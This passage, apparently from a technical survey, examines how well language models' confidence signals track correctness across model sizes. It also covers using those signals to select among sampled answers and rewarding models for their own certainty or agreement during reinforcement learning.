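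Their simplified theory explains why more scale might not help much. Suppose the frequency of the word at rank $i$ is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. After training on $m$ words, the chance of producing a word that the model has seen only once falls as

$$m^{\,1/\alpha-1}$$

For the stories, $\alpha$ is 1.114, giving an exponent of −0.10. If model size and training data grow together, a tenfold increase cuts the error by only 21%, since $10^{-0.10}$ is 0.79. Halving the error takes about a thousandfold increase, and cutting it to a tenth takes a ten-billionfold one.

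The measured exponents for the two kinds of prose averaged about −0.05. They were near zero for the older families, Llama 2 and Pythia, and about −0.13 for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Even at −0.13, a tenfold increase in model size removes only 26% of the error. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, so the error halves with each tenfold increase. These results suggest that token entropy averaged over a long text partly reflects the text's length, and that larger models have much the same problem. They don't measure whether entropy can identify wrong answers. Instruction tuning lowers entropy, but lowers it too far in the largest models.

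### How calibration improves when confidence stays the same

If a model gives a confidence of 0.9 for every answer and 40% of its answers are right, its calibration error is 0.50. If a larger version gives the same confidence but gets 85% right, its calibration error is only 0.05, but AUROC is 0.5 for both models.

BAS has the same weakness. At a fixed confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.90 and a wrong one −1.40, so the average score increases from −0.48 to 0.55 as accuracy rises from 40% to 85%. Wu and colleagues' finding that more accurate models have higher BAS therefore partly results from how the score is calculated.

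Real models come close to this. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) measured the stated confidence of eleven instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on TruthfulQA and on grade-school science questions from ARC-Challenge. Every model's median confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both sets.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
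|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.337 | 0.497 | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.665 | 0.210 | 0.492 |
| 3 billion | 0.750 | 0.229 | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 0.879 | 0.043 | 0.579 |
| 14 billion | 0.918 | 0.023 | 0.655 |

Calibration error falls by 95%, while AUROC rises from chance to a modest level. A fixed confidence can't explain the rise in AUROC, but the rise doesn't appear in every case. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters answered 89.2% of the same questions correctly, but its AUROC on them was only 0.509, compared with 0.640 on TruthfulQA. Every model below 2 billion parameters was close to chance on both sets.

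Shen also tested whether the confidences could be used to decide which answers to accept while keeping the error rate under 20%. With 200 labelled questions to set the confidence threshold, a statistical guarantee of staying under that limit was possible in only three of 22 combinations of model and question set. One was Qwen2.5-14B on ARC-Challenge, where the threshold accepted 99.8% of answers and 8.1% of those were wrong. Accepting every answer would have given an error rate of 8.2%, so the confidences contributed almost nothing. On TruthfulQA, using the threshold reduced the same model's error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%, but more than half of its answers were rejected.

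The smallest models are also harder to recalibrate. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of each confidence by a constant, so any confidence above 0.5 stays above 0.5. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, so temperature scaling can't bring its calibration error below 0.276, and Shen measured 0.283. A method that can also shift the log-odds up or down reduced the error to 0.060.

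### Token probabilities and agreement

In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) measured token-probability confidence on 7,731 facts. For each fact, they computed the log-probability of one sentence per candidate answer and used a softmax to turn these into probabilities. They took the highest probability as the model's confidence. Calibration error fell as size grew in every family of models that write text token by token, across sizes from 125 million to 12 billion parameters. But accuracy also rose with size, and Kissling and colleagues worry that this rise accounts for most of the drop in calibration error.

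We can roughly estimate how far that worry is justified. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. Shen tested Gemma 3, and so did Kissling and colleagues, so we can compare the two signals in the same three models, though on different questions.

| Signal | Parameters | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
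|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 billion | 0.255 | 0.687 | 0.94 |
| Stated confidence | 4 billion | 0.726 | 0.224 | 0.95 |
| Stated confidence | 12 billion | 0.892 | 0.068 | 0.96 |
| Token probability | 1 billion | 0.236 | 0.350 | 0.59 |
| Token probability | 4 billion | 0.405 | 0.267 | 0.67 |
| Token probability | 12 billion | 0.539 | 0.193 | 0.73 |

As models grow, their stated confidence barely changes, while their accuracy more than triples. Token-probability confidence rises by about 15 points as accuracy rises by 30. The calibration error falls because accuracy, which starts lower, rises faster than confidence.

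Token probabilities also seem to become more informative with model size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 or 0), so lower is better. Confidence that always equals the model's accuracy $a$ scores $a(1-a)$. This baseline is 0.235 for both Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, because their accuracies, 0.376 and 0.622, are about equally far from one half. Token-probability confidence scored 0.190 in the smaller model and 0.130 in the larger one.

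Some of that difference comes from calibration. If the gap between confidence and accuracy is about the same at all confidence levels, calibration contributes the square of the calibration error, which is 0.029 for the smaller model and 0.007 for the larger one. Subtracting it leaves 0.161 and 0.123. By this estimate, confidence accounts for about 31% of the variation in correctness in the smaller model and 48% in the larger one. The same calculation shows this share rising with size in each of the other families, though the approximation is poor for the smallest models. The signal must partly reflect the difficulty of the question, since some questions offered about six candidates and others sixty.

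This doesn't fit well with the table from Kapikiran and colleagues, where average log-probability ranked answers better in a 3-billion-parameter model than in GPT-4.1. The comparison within families is better evidence about the effect of size, but it only covers models up to 12 billion parameters, and it concerns choosing from a list of candidates instead of writing an answer.

In base models that answer directly, average agreement among samples is close to accuracy at every size. A small model that is often wrong also gives samples that often disagree, so there is little miscalibration for greater size to remove. Many post-trained models are overconfident, and their calibration error can fall as accuracy rises, as in the fixed-confidence example. Their error is largest when their samples always agree, in which case it equals one minus accuracy. This upper limit falls from 0.7 to 0.1 as accuracy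 rises from 30% to 90%. Nakkiran and colleagues found little relationship between accuracy and calibration error beyond the effect of this limit.

Kissling and colleagues also measured a kind of agreement, by rewording each statement in five ways and computing the entropy of the answers. In their table, this signal's calibration error rises with model size in every family. In Gemma 3, for example, it rises from 0.128 at 270 million parameters to 0.436 at 12 billion. This contradicts their statement that calibration improves with size for all their signals. It is only weak evidence that agreement itself becomes a worse signal, because the score they used is one minus an entropy, which isn't a probability.

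### Reasoning and training

Newer models are often both larger and trained differently, so an improvement between generations may come from training rather than size. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) kept size fixed in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* by using one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They generated its answers before training it to state its uncertainty about them. Because the answers stayed the same, higher accuracy can't explain any improvement in the uncertainty estimates.

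They trained the model in two ways, both with GRPO. One rewarded it for stating an uncertainty close to 1 when its answer was wrong and close to 0 when it was right. The other used a target based on how widely several sampled answers differed in meaning, which Jenane and colleagues had converted into a probability of error using labelled examples. Both versions therefore need labelled data. They trained the model on factual questions and used the mathematics problems to test whether the skill carries over.

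| Method | Calibration error, factual | AUROC, factual | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Trained on correctness | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Trained on disagreement | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

Letting the model reason about its uncertainty raised AUROC on factual questions by 14 points, about the same as the difference Shen found between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. Training added another 15 to 17 points. On mathematics, training added fewer than 5, so a large part of what the model learned was specific to the kind of question. Still, a 7-billion-parameter model can have usable information about its errors even when its stated confidence predicts them little better than chance.

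This training targeted uncertainty directly. Ordinary reasoning training rewards correct final answers, and its effect on stated confidence is harder to isolate. Wu and colleagues' results on SimpleQA offer some evidence. The table below again estimates average confidence by adding calibration error to accuracy. Its last column measures how well confidence ranks the answers. AURC is the error rate among accepted answers when a user accepts them from most to least confident, averaged over every possible stopping point. A random order gives an AURC equal to the overall error rate, so the further AURC falls below that rate, the more the ranking helps.

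| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence | Gain from ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.085 | 0.841 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Mistral Small | 0.109 | 0.826 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.202 | 0.688 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large | 0.287 | 0.642 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.194 | 0.681 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.089 | 0.842 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.214 | 0.705 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
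| Grok-3 | 0.329 | 0.601 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 0.196 | 0.608 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.120 | 0.585 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.176 | 0.490 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.299 | 0.527 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

The first eight are conventional chat models. Their implied confidence is about 0.9 regardless of size, and the larger Mistral and GPT-4o models have lower calibration errors than the smaller ones mainly because they are more accurate. Grok-3 Mini, gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1 were trained to reason at length, and DeepSeek-V3.2 can be used with or without long reasoning. For these four, stated confidence is lower on questions they mostly get wrong, and ranking answers by confidence helps more than it does for the chat models. gpt-oss is less accurate than GPT-4o but has a lower calibration error, which is the opposite of what a fixed confidence would produce.

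The four reasoning models also differ from the others in age and maker, and the uncertainty in each AURC is about 0.03 or 0.04, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single comparison. The pattern agrees with the results of Del and colleagues, whose reasoning models of 8 to 30 billion parameters had AUROCs of about 0.69 to 0.74 for a single stated confidence. Shen's instruction-tuned models never exceeded an AUROC of 0.66, although they answered different questions. Reasoning training probably improves stated confidence more than size does, at least above a few billion parameters. But even the reasoning models were badly overconfident on SimpleQA, with calibration errors of 0.49 or more.

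### The largest models

How well calibrated a large model appears depends heavily on the test. GPT-4o was right on 91.3% of MedQA questions, 21.4% of SimpleQA questions and 11.7% of AIME problems. Its calibration errors were 0.035, 0.705 and 0.738, respectively, while its implied average confidence stayed between about 0.85 and 0.95. On MedQA alone, it would look almost perfectly calibrated. Any model that keeps its confidence near 0.9 will look well calibrated on a test where it answers about 90% of the questions correctly. Falling calibration errors on older benchmarks are therefore poor evidence that newer models' confidence tracks correctness better.

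Wu and colleagues describe GPT-4o and Grok-3 as frontier models, but much stronger ones had replaced both by late 2026. It is unclear whether their results hold for those newer models, because training has changed along with size. A useful test would need to ask questions that the newest models often get wrong, and report both how well the models' confidence ranks their answers and how well it is calibrated.

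## Can uncertainty pick the best of several answers?

When a model answers the same question several times, a right answer often appears among the wrong ones. No selection method can do better than a hypothetical oracle that picks a right answer whenever the model sampled one. Majority voting is the baseline because it takes almost no extra computation once the samples exist.

### Counting the answers

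Sampling several answers and returning the most frequent one, a method called self-consistency, can raise accuracy considerably. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-8B solves 68% of the problems in the AIME 2025 competition with one sample and 82% when returning the most frequent of 512 answers. The 511 extra samples per question use 100 million more tokens.

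A right answer with only 20% of the votes still wins if the wrong answers all differ, but if they coincide, voting lowers accuracy. Taubenfeld and colleagues calculate that with two possible answers, a model that is right 60% of the time needs 40 votes to reach 90% accuracy. By the same arithmetic, 40 votes lower a model's accuracy from 40% to 10%.

Long reasoning makes wrong answers match more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of the same models on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds only a weak link between the level of agreement and whether the majority is right. Correlations were below 0.6 in all twelve combinations tested and did not rise steadily with model size. In one comparison, the majority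 was wrong about half the time even when at least 80% of the samples agreed, both for GPT-4.1 and for a much smaller "nano" model.

### Picking the most certain answer

Best-of-N selection scores each of $N$ answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Kang and colleagues used self-certainty as the score and sampled up to 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 64 samples, or 32 for LiveBench-Math. The last row shows results for a weighted vote, which the next part explains.

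| Method | LiveBench-Math | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) | CRUXEval (code reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 17.7 | 82.1 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Highest self-certainty | 22.0 | 88.9 | 56.7 | 45.8 |
| Majority vote | 26.3 | 91.0 | 63.4 | 50.4 |
| Vote weighted by rank | 26.7 | 91.0 | 64.1 | 50.9 |

Self-certainty clearly beats taking the first answer, but it loses to majority voting on all four tests. It also lost with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model of the same size, which scored 84.1% with self-certainty and 87.6% with voting over 64 samples. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that P(True) also did worse than majority voting in tests of nine models with 2 to 123 billion parameters. Keeping the most confident answer lowered accuracy relative to majority voting by 1.9% with five samples and 4.5% with ten.

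With more samples, a wrong answer is more likely to get an unusually high score by chance, while a vote averages out such outliers. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) gives this explanation for why another signal, based on the network's internal state, fails. Choosing the answer with the highest average self-certainty works even worse. On MATH, its accuracy fell from 46.9% with eight samples to 32.9% with 64. The average for a common answer settles near the middle of the range, so a rare answer with one very certain sample usually wins.

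Best-of-N is still useful for tasks like writing code, where voting doesn't work because two correct programs rarely match word for word. On a code-writing test, Kang and colleagues found that choosing a program by self-certainty beat a single zero-temperature answer for models of both 8 and 32 billion parameters. Asking the model to pick the most consistent program helped only the larger model.

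### Weighting the votes

A weighted vote combines the two signals by giving confident samples more votes. Kang and colleagues rank the samples by self-certainty and give the sample at rank $r$

$$v(r)=(N-r+1)^p$$

votes, a version of the Borda count used in elections. Setting $p=0$ gives ordinary majority voting, and a very large $p$ gives best-of-N. Taubenfeld and colleagues instead turn the confidence $c_i$ of each sample into a weight with a softmax,

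$$w_i=\frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

and add up the weights behind each answer. A high temperature $T$ makes the weights nearly equal, and a low one hands the decision to the most confident sample.

Suppose three of eight samples give the answer 24, with confidences 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The other five give 18, with confidences 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30.

| Rule | Total for 24 | Total for 18 | Choice |
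|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| Sum of confidences | 2.55 | 2.00 | 24 |
| Borda, $p=0.3$ | 5.4 | 6.8 | 18 |
| Borda, $p=1.2$ | 31.0 | 19.2 | 24 |
| Softmax, $T=1$ | 0.48 | 0.52 | 18 |
| Softmax, $T=0.5$ | 0.59 | 0.41 | 24 |

If 24 is right and five samples made the same mistake with low confidence, weighting the votes corrects the result. But 18 could be right, and the other three samples could have misread the question in the same way and reasoned fluently from there. The confidences could be the same in both cases, and in the second, weighting would replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one. Weighting improves accuracy only if the first case is more common than the second.

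Real confidences are often much closer together. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a right answer has a self-certainty of 17.81 and a wrong one 17.13. Three votes at the higher value add up to 53.4 and five at the lower value to 85.7, so a plain sum does little more than break ties. Using ranks or a low temperature magnifies such small differences. Even so, Borda voting with $p=1.2$ averaged 56.5% over the four tests and both sample sizes, against 56.1% for majority voting. Zhou and colleagues found a much larger gap between the two uses of self-certainty. With 256 samples from models of about 4 to 32 billion parameters, best-of-N scored 73.9% and the rank-weighted vote 79.6%.

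Taubenfeld and colleagues report somewhat larger gains. Weighting votes by P(True) raised accuracy relative to majority voting by 1.6% with five samples and 1.1% with ten. The reduction in computation is more impressive, since majority voting needed 18.6 samples on average to match weighted voting with ten. Much of the accuracy gain comes from breaking ties, which are common with few samples. Using confidence only to break ties raised accuracy by 1.3% with five samples and 0.7% with ten.

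The method also uses some labels, because Taubenfeld and colleagues chose the temperature using the correct answers to a tenth of the questions. When they used P(True) directly as the weight, the gain with 30 samples shrank from 0.9% to 0.4%. With a bad temperature, the method can do worse than majority voting. With stated confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 and $T=1$, its accuracy with 30 samples was 2.6% lower.

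In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), weighting 16 answers from gpt-4.1-nano by its stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, beat plain voting on a set of eight classification tasks. But the plain vote used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so the change of prompt could explain part of the difference.

All of these rules score well below the oracle. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares them on TriviaQA, using 16 samples per question from a model fine-tuned to state its confidence. Majority voting scored 78.6%, the most confident answer 77.8%, the weighted vote 79.1% and the oracle 87.2%. Weighting therefore closed only 0.5 points of the 8.6-point gap between majority voting and the oracle. Kang and colleagues also found that the oracle scored much higher. Lucky guesses inflate the oracle's score, though, especially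 on multiple-choice questions. Sixteen random guesses among four options include the right one 99% of the time.

### Discarding doubtful reasoning

A single average can hide a short stretch where the reasoning went wrong. Fu and colleagues therefore designed DeepConf, which looks for the least certain stretch of each reasoning trace. At each position $i$, it computes a confidence from the $k$ most likely tokens,

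$$C_i=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

Like self-certainty, $C_i$ is high when the model is certain. DeepConf averages $C_i$ over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each trace by its lowest window average. It then keeps the highest-scoring 10% of traces and takes a vote among them, weighted by score.

Fu and colleagues tested five reasoning models of 8 to 120 billion parameters, drawing 512 traces per question. Weighting the traces by confidence without filtering them left average accuracy unchanged at 83.0%. Keeping only the 10% of traces whose least confident stretch scored highest raised it to 84.4%. Filtering by average confidence over the whole trace gave 83.9%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on finding the least confident stretch. Filtering by confidence in the first tenth of the trace lowered accuracy to 81.9%.

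The gains differ greatly between models. The table averages accuracy over the four mathematics competitions that all five models took.

| Model | Majority vote | DeepConf, top 10% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 82.9 | 88.2 | +5.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9 | 77.5 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.5 | 81.9 | +1.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.3 | 92.1 | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.3 | 93.2 | −0.1 |

Size doesn't explain the largest gain. DeepSeek-8B is Qwen3-8B after further training on the output of a larger DeepSeek model, so the models in the top two rows have the same number of parameters. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B gain nearly the same amount, and filtering removes about 7% of the errors in both. The gpt-oss models had less room to improve, but filtering didn't help them at either size.

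DeepConf's best-known result is 99.9% accuracy on AIME 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, against 97.0% for majority voting. The variant that achieved this scores only the last 2,048 tokens of each trace. On another competition, HMMT 2025, the same variant lowered the model's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. HMMT 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and drawing new traces for the same problems can't reduce the uncertainty due to the small number of problems. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems where the model is confidently wrong.

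DeepConf can also stop a trace early, once its confidence drops below a threshold set from 16 complete traces. On the competitions, this cut the number of tokens by 44% to 85% for three of the models, usually with little or no loss of accuracy.

DeepConf's score may not measure confidence in the reasoning. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) finds that, across 8,000 traces from one small reasoning model, the score mostly reflects the length of the trace. A longer trace has more windows, so at least one of them is more likely to have low confidence. Ranking the traces by length worked at least as well as ranking them by any confidence score tested. Once the effect of length was removed, the lowest-window score did no better than chance on either of two mathematics tests. Kang and colleagues had found that length had little effect on self-certainty, but they tested short answers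 from a conventional chat model. Anyone who filters long reasoning by confidence should therefore check whether it works better than choosing shorter traces.

### Replications and model size

Later tests suggest that confidence usually adds little to a vote. Althoubi compared confidence-based methods with majority voting in 280 combinations of method, test and model, covering eight models. The confidence-based methods weren't significantly better in any combination after correction for the number of comparisons. Voting weighted by confidence chose the same answer as majority voting 98.5% of the time and was right in 56.3% of the remaining cases. It could therefore be at most 0.8 percentage points more accurate, and only 0.2 points more accurate if the majority was right in all the other disagreements. Gains that small are hard to detect on short tests, so Althoubi's result doesn't rule them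 out.

*Adapter Thickets* (2026) reports a gain in that range, 0.5 points of accuracy over plain voting, for an untrained base model with 160 votes. Its method kept only the answers from each voter with the highest average log-probability, and used labelled questions to choose how many to keep. Filtering did not improve accuracy in the group of answers whose errors were most correlated, which fits Althoubi's finding about reasoning. When samples repeat the same mistake, there are few dissenting votes for filtering to promote. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports 43.8% for the best version of DeepConf and 43.2% for majority voting on tasks that involve operating websites.

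*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its method, CDG, weights votes by how confidence changes along the trace. CDG beat majority voting by 5.4% on average and DeepConf's end-of-trace score by 1.7%, which implies that DeepConf also beat majority voting by nearly 4%. The improvements were largest on hard competitions such as AIME 2025, which have few problems.

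Taubenfeld and colleagues compared the widest range of model sizes. The table shows how often P(True) scored a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion) | 60.0% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (3, 14 and 72 billion) | 57.9% | 60.9% | 59.6% |
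| Mistral (8, 22 and 123 billion) | 63.2% | 72.0% | 61.7% |

The middle-sized model does best in every family, so greater size helps only up to a point. One possible reason is that larger models are more often confident when they are wrong, as Tan and colleagues found for factual questions.

Below 2 billion parameters, P(True) can do worse than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.47 for Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. The quarter of answers with the highest P(True) were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% of all answers. The paper attributes this partly to sampling at a high temperature, so the result doesn't establish a minimum model size for using P(True). Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters was still above chance on all four of Taubenfeld and colleagues' question sets.

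A signal can also reverse direction without any change in model size. Althoubi found that, with the same model weights, a higher log-probability of the answer could predict a right answer when reasoning was off and a wrong one when it was on.

### Choosing among training checkpoints

Uncertainty can also help to choose between versions of a model. Reinforcement learning is unstable, so developers save copies called checkpoints along the way and must decide which to use. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, score a checkpoint $C$ by its recent rewards on the questions with the most uncertain answers:

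$$\text{Score}(C)=\frac{1}{|W_p(C)|}\sum_{s\in W_p(C)}R_s$$

Here $W_p(C)$ is the $p$% of questions from the last 100 training steps whose answers had the lowest average log-probability, and $R_s$ is the average reward of the eight answers to question $s$. With eight questions per step and $p=3$, the score uses 24 questions. The idea is that success on hard questions predicts success on new questions better than success on easy questions does. The training log already contains all the data needed to compute the score.

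Nguyen and colleagues trained three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems, saved ten checkpoints per run and tested the chosen checkpoints on four benchmarks. Their method was best or tied for best in 20 of 36 comparisons. Its accuracy averaged 19.9% across all 36, against 18.7% for the last checkpoint and 18.4% for the checkpoint with the highest average training reward. About 60% of the advantage over the last checkpoint came from the AMC 2023 competition, which has only 50 problems. They also chose $p$ by accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four benchmarks, which favours their method on that benchmark.

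This method also needs labelled answers. It uses uncertainty to pick the questions, but the rewards that rank the checkpoints come from training with an answer key. *NEX* (2026) ranks variants of a model using the activity of their neurons on a small set of unlabelled problems. Its rankings matched the variants' accuracy better than rankings by entropy or average log-probability did.

### Adding a hundred labels

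A few labels might make the weights in a vote more reliable. *SupportChain* (Gu, 2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-9B on questions that require facts from several documents, such as who is married to the performer of a certain song. The method splits the question into steps, searches for passages at each step and has the model quote a sentence supporting each partial answer. Separate runs can plan the steps differently and reach different answers.

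A logistic regression then estimates how likely each run $e$ is to be right. Its 16 inputs describe the run, for example whether every quote really occurs in its passage and whether the last step agrees with the final answer. The estimate, $r(e)$, is the run's reliability. For each answer $a$, SupportChain combines the reliabilities of the group of runs $G(a)$ that reached it:

$$S(a)=1-\prod_{e\in G(a)}\big(1-r(e)\big)$$

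If the runs were independent, the support would be the probability that at least one of them is reliable. Two runs with reliability 0.3 give a support of $1-0.7^2=0.51$, so a single run with reliability 0.8 outweighs them. Because the runs come from the same model and share its mistakes, the support overstates the chance of being right, but the method uses it only to rank the answers.

The table compares ways of merging the same four runs on five sets of 1,000 questions each. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

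| Merging rule | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | NQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 59.6 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 59.2 | 57.4 |
| Model chooses | 59.8 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| Support | 63.0 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 61.4 | 57.4 |
| Oracle | 69.6 | 81.8 | 82.7 | 69.5 | 61.5 |

Support is significantly better than majority voting on three datasets and about as good on the other two. On average, it scores 1.4 points higher, closing about a fifth of the gap between majority voting and the oracle. Gu fitted the regression on 1,500 labelled questions, but results with only 100 were not significantly different. The labelled questions should be similar to the ones being answered, since a regression fitted on MuSiQue lost 7.5 points on 2Wiki.

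Part of the gain comes from which answer each method returns, rather than from better weights. Gu treats two answers as equal if the words of one contain those of the other, and the majority vote returns the first answer in the winning group. In one example, the vote returned a rambling text that named two men and so counted as agreeing with both. Support instead returns the answer from the most reliable run. When Gu gave every run the same reliability, support lost 2.2 points on MuSiQue and 0.6 on HotpotQA but nothing on 2Wiki. A vote among three runs of the same kind is a fairer test, because it leaves out the single-pass reading that produced the rambling text. In that test, support beat majority voting by 0.9 points on average, and the difference was significant on four of the five sets.

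These results show that, with a 9-billion-parameter reader, a small labelled set can improve on counting votes. Gu tested only one size of model and didn't compare support with votes weighted by token probability or P(True), so we don't know how much the labels add to an uncertainty signal.

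## What happens when a model is rewarded for its own certainty?

Unlike choosing among finished answers, training on certainty or agreement changes the model, and therefore the signal too. In each round, a program scores the model's rollouts by one of these signals, and the update, usually GRPO, makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The next round's scores come from the updated model.

In the earlier example, five of the eight samples gave the answer 12, two gave 15 and one gave 9. If the reward is agreement with the majority, the samples that gave 12 get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0, which GRPO converts into advantages of 0.77 and −1.29. Even if 15 is the right answer, each sample that gave it gets the same negative advantage as the one that gave 9, so the update discourages both answers equally per sample.

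Despite this risk, the first papers reported large gains, often close to those from training with an answer key. Nearly all their models had between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters, and the largest had 32 billion.

### Rewarding certainty

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models with self-certainty as the only reward, a method they named Intuitor. They used base versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and 7,500 competition mathematics problems, sampling seven responses per problem. For comparison, they also trained both models with rewards based on the correct answers, and the larger one with rewards based on majority voting. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy in per cent. The last two columns are tests of writing and understanding code.

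| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

On mathematics, rewarding self-certainty produced about three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers, and rewarding agreement with the majority vote produced nearly all of it. On code, rewarding self-certainty worked best, although the training problems contained no code. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to rewarding the whole chain of reasoning instead of only its final answer. They also trained the model on programming problems, with somewhat different settings, and it scored 15.3% and 41.1% on the two code tests, almost the same as after training on mathematics. So what the model learned probably wasn't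 specific to mathematics or code.

Two other methods reward low entropy. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, introduced EM-RL, which comes in two versions:

$$r_{\text{token}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}H_t \qquad\qquad r_{\text{sequence}}=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution at position $t$. The first version favours rollouts in which the model had few plausible options at each step, while the second favours rollouts that are probable as a whole. Both are sums rather than averages, so if two rollouts have the same certainty per token, the shorter one gets the higher reward.

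Agarwal and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 35,000 mathematics questions and another on 25,000 programming questions, with four rollouts per question. On most tests, EM-RL performed about as well as GRPO trained with correct answers. It did better than GRPO on LeetCode (programming) and on two mathematics sets, Minerva and AMC. The researchers stopped each run early based on its score on a validation set. If that score was accuracy, labels helped decide when to stop, which matters because longer training often reverses the gains.

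RENT, the method in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), also uses negative entropy as the reward. The paper reports improvements across model families and sizes on five benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. For most of these benchmarks, the models were trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers. Entropy over the last few tokens of a response correlated best with accuracy, which suggests that certainty about the stated answer is a better indicator of accuracy than certainty about the reasoning before it.

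### Rewarding agreement

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, also trained on the test questions, using majority voting. The method samples 64 answers to each question, takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label, and gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches it. To save computation, the update uses only 32 of the 64 answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after training, with a separate run for each benchmark. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

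| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
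| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

TTRL's average gain is 24 points on MATH-500 but only 2 on GPQA. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, TTRL did nearly as well as training on the same test questions with their correct answers. Training on one benchmark also improved the model's scores on the others, so it didn't just memorise its own majority answers.

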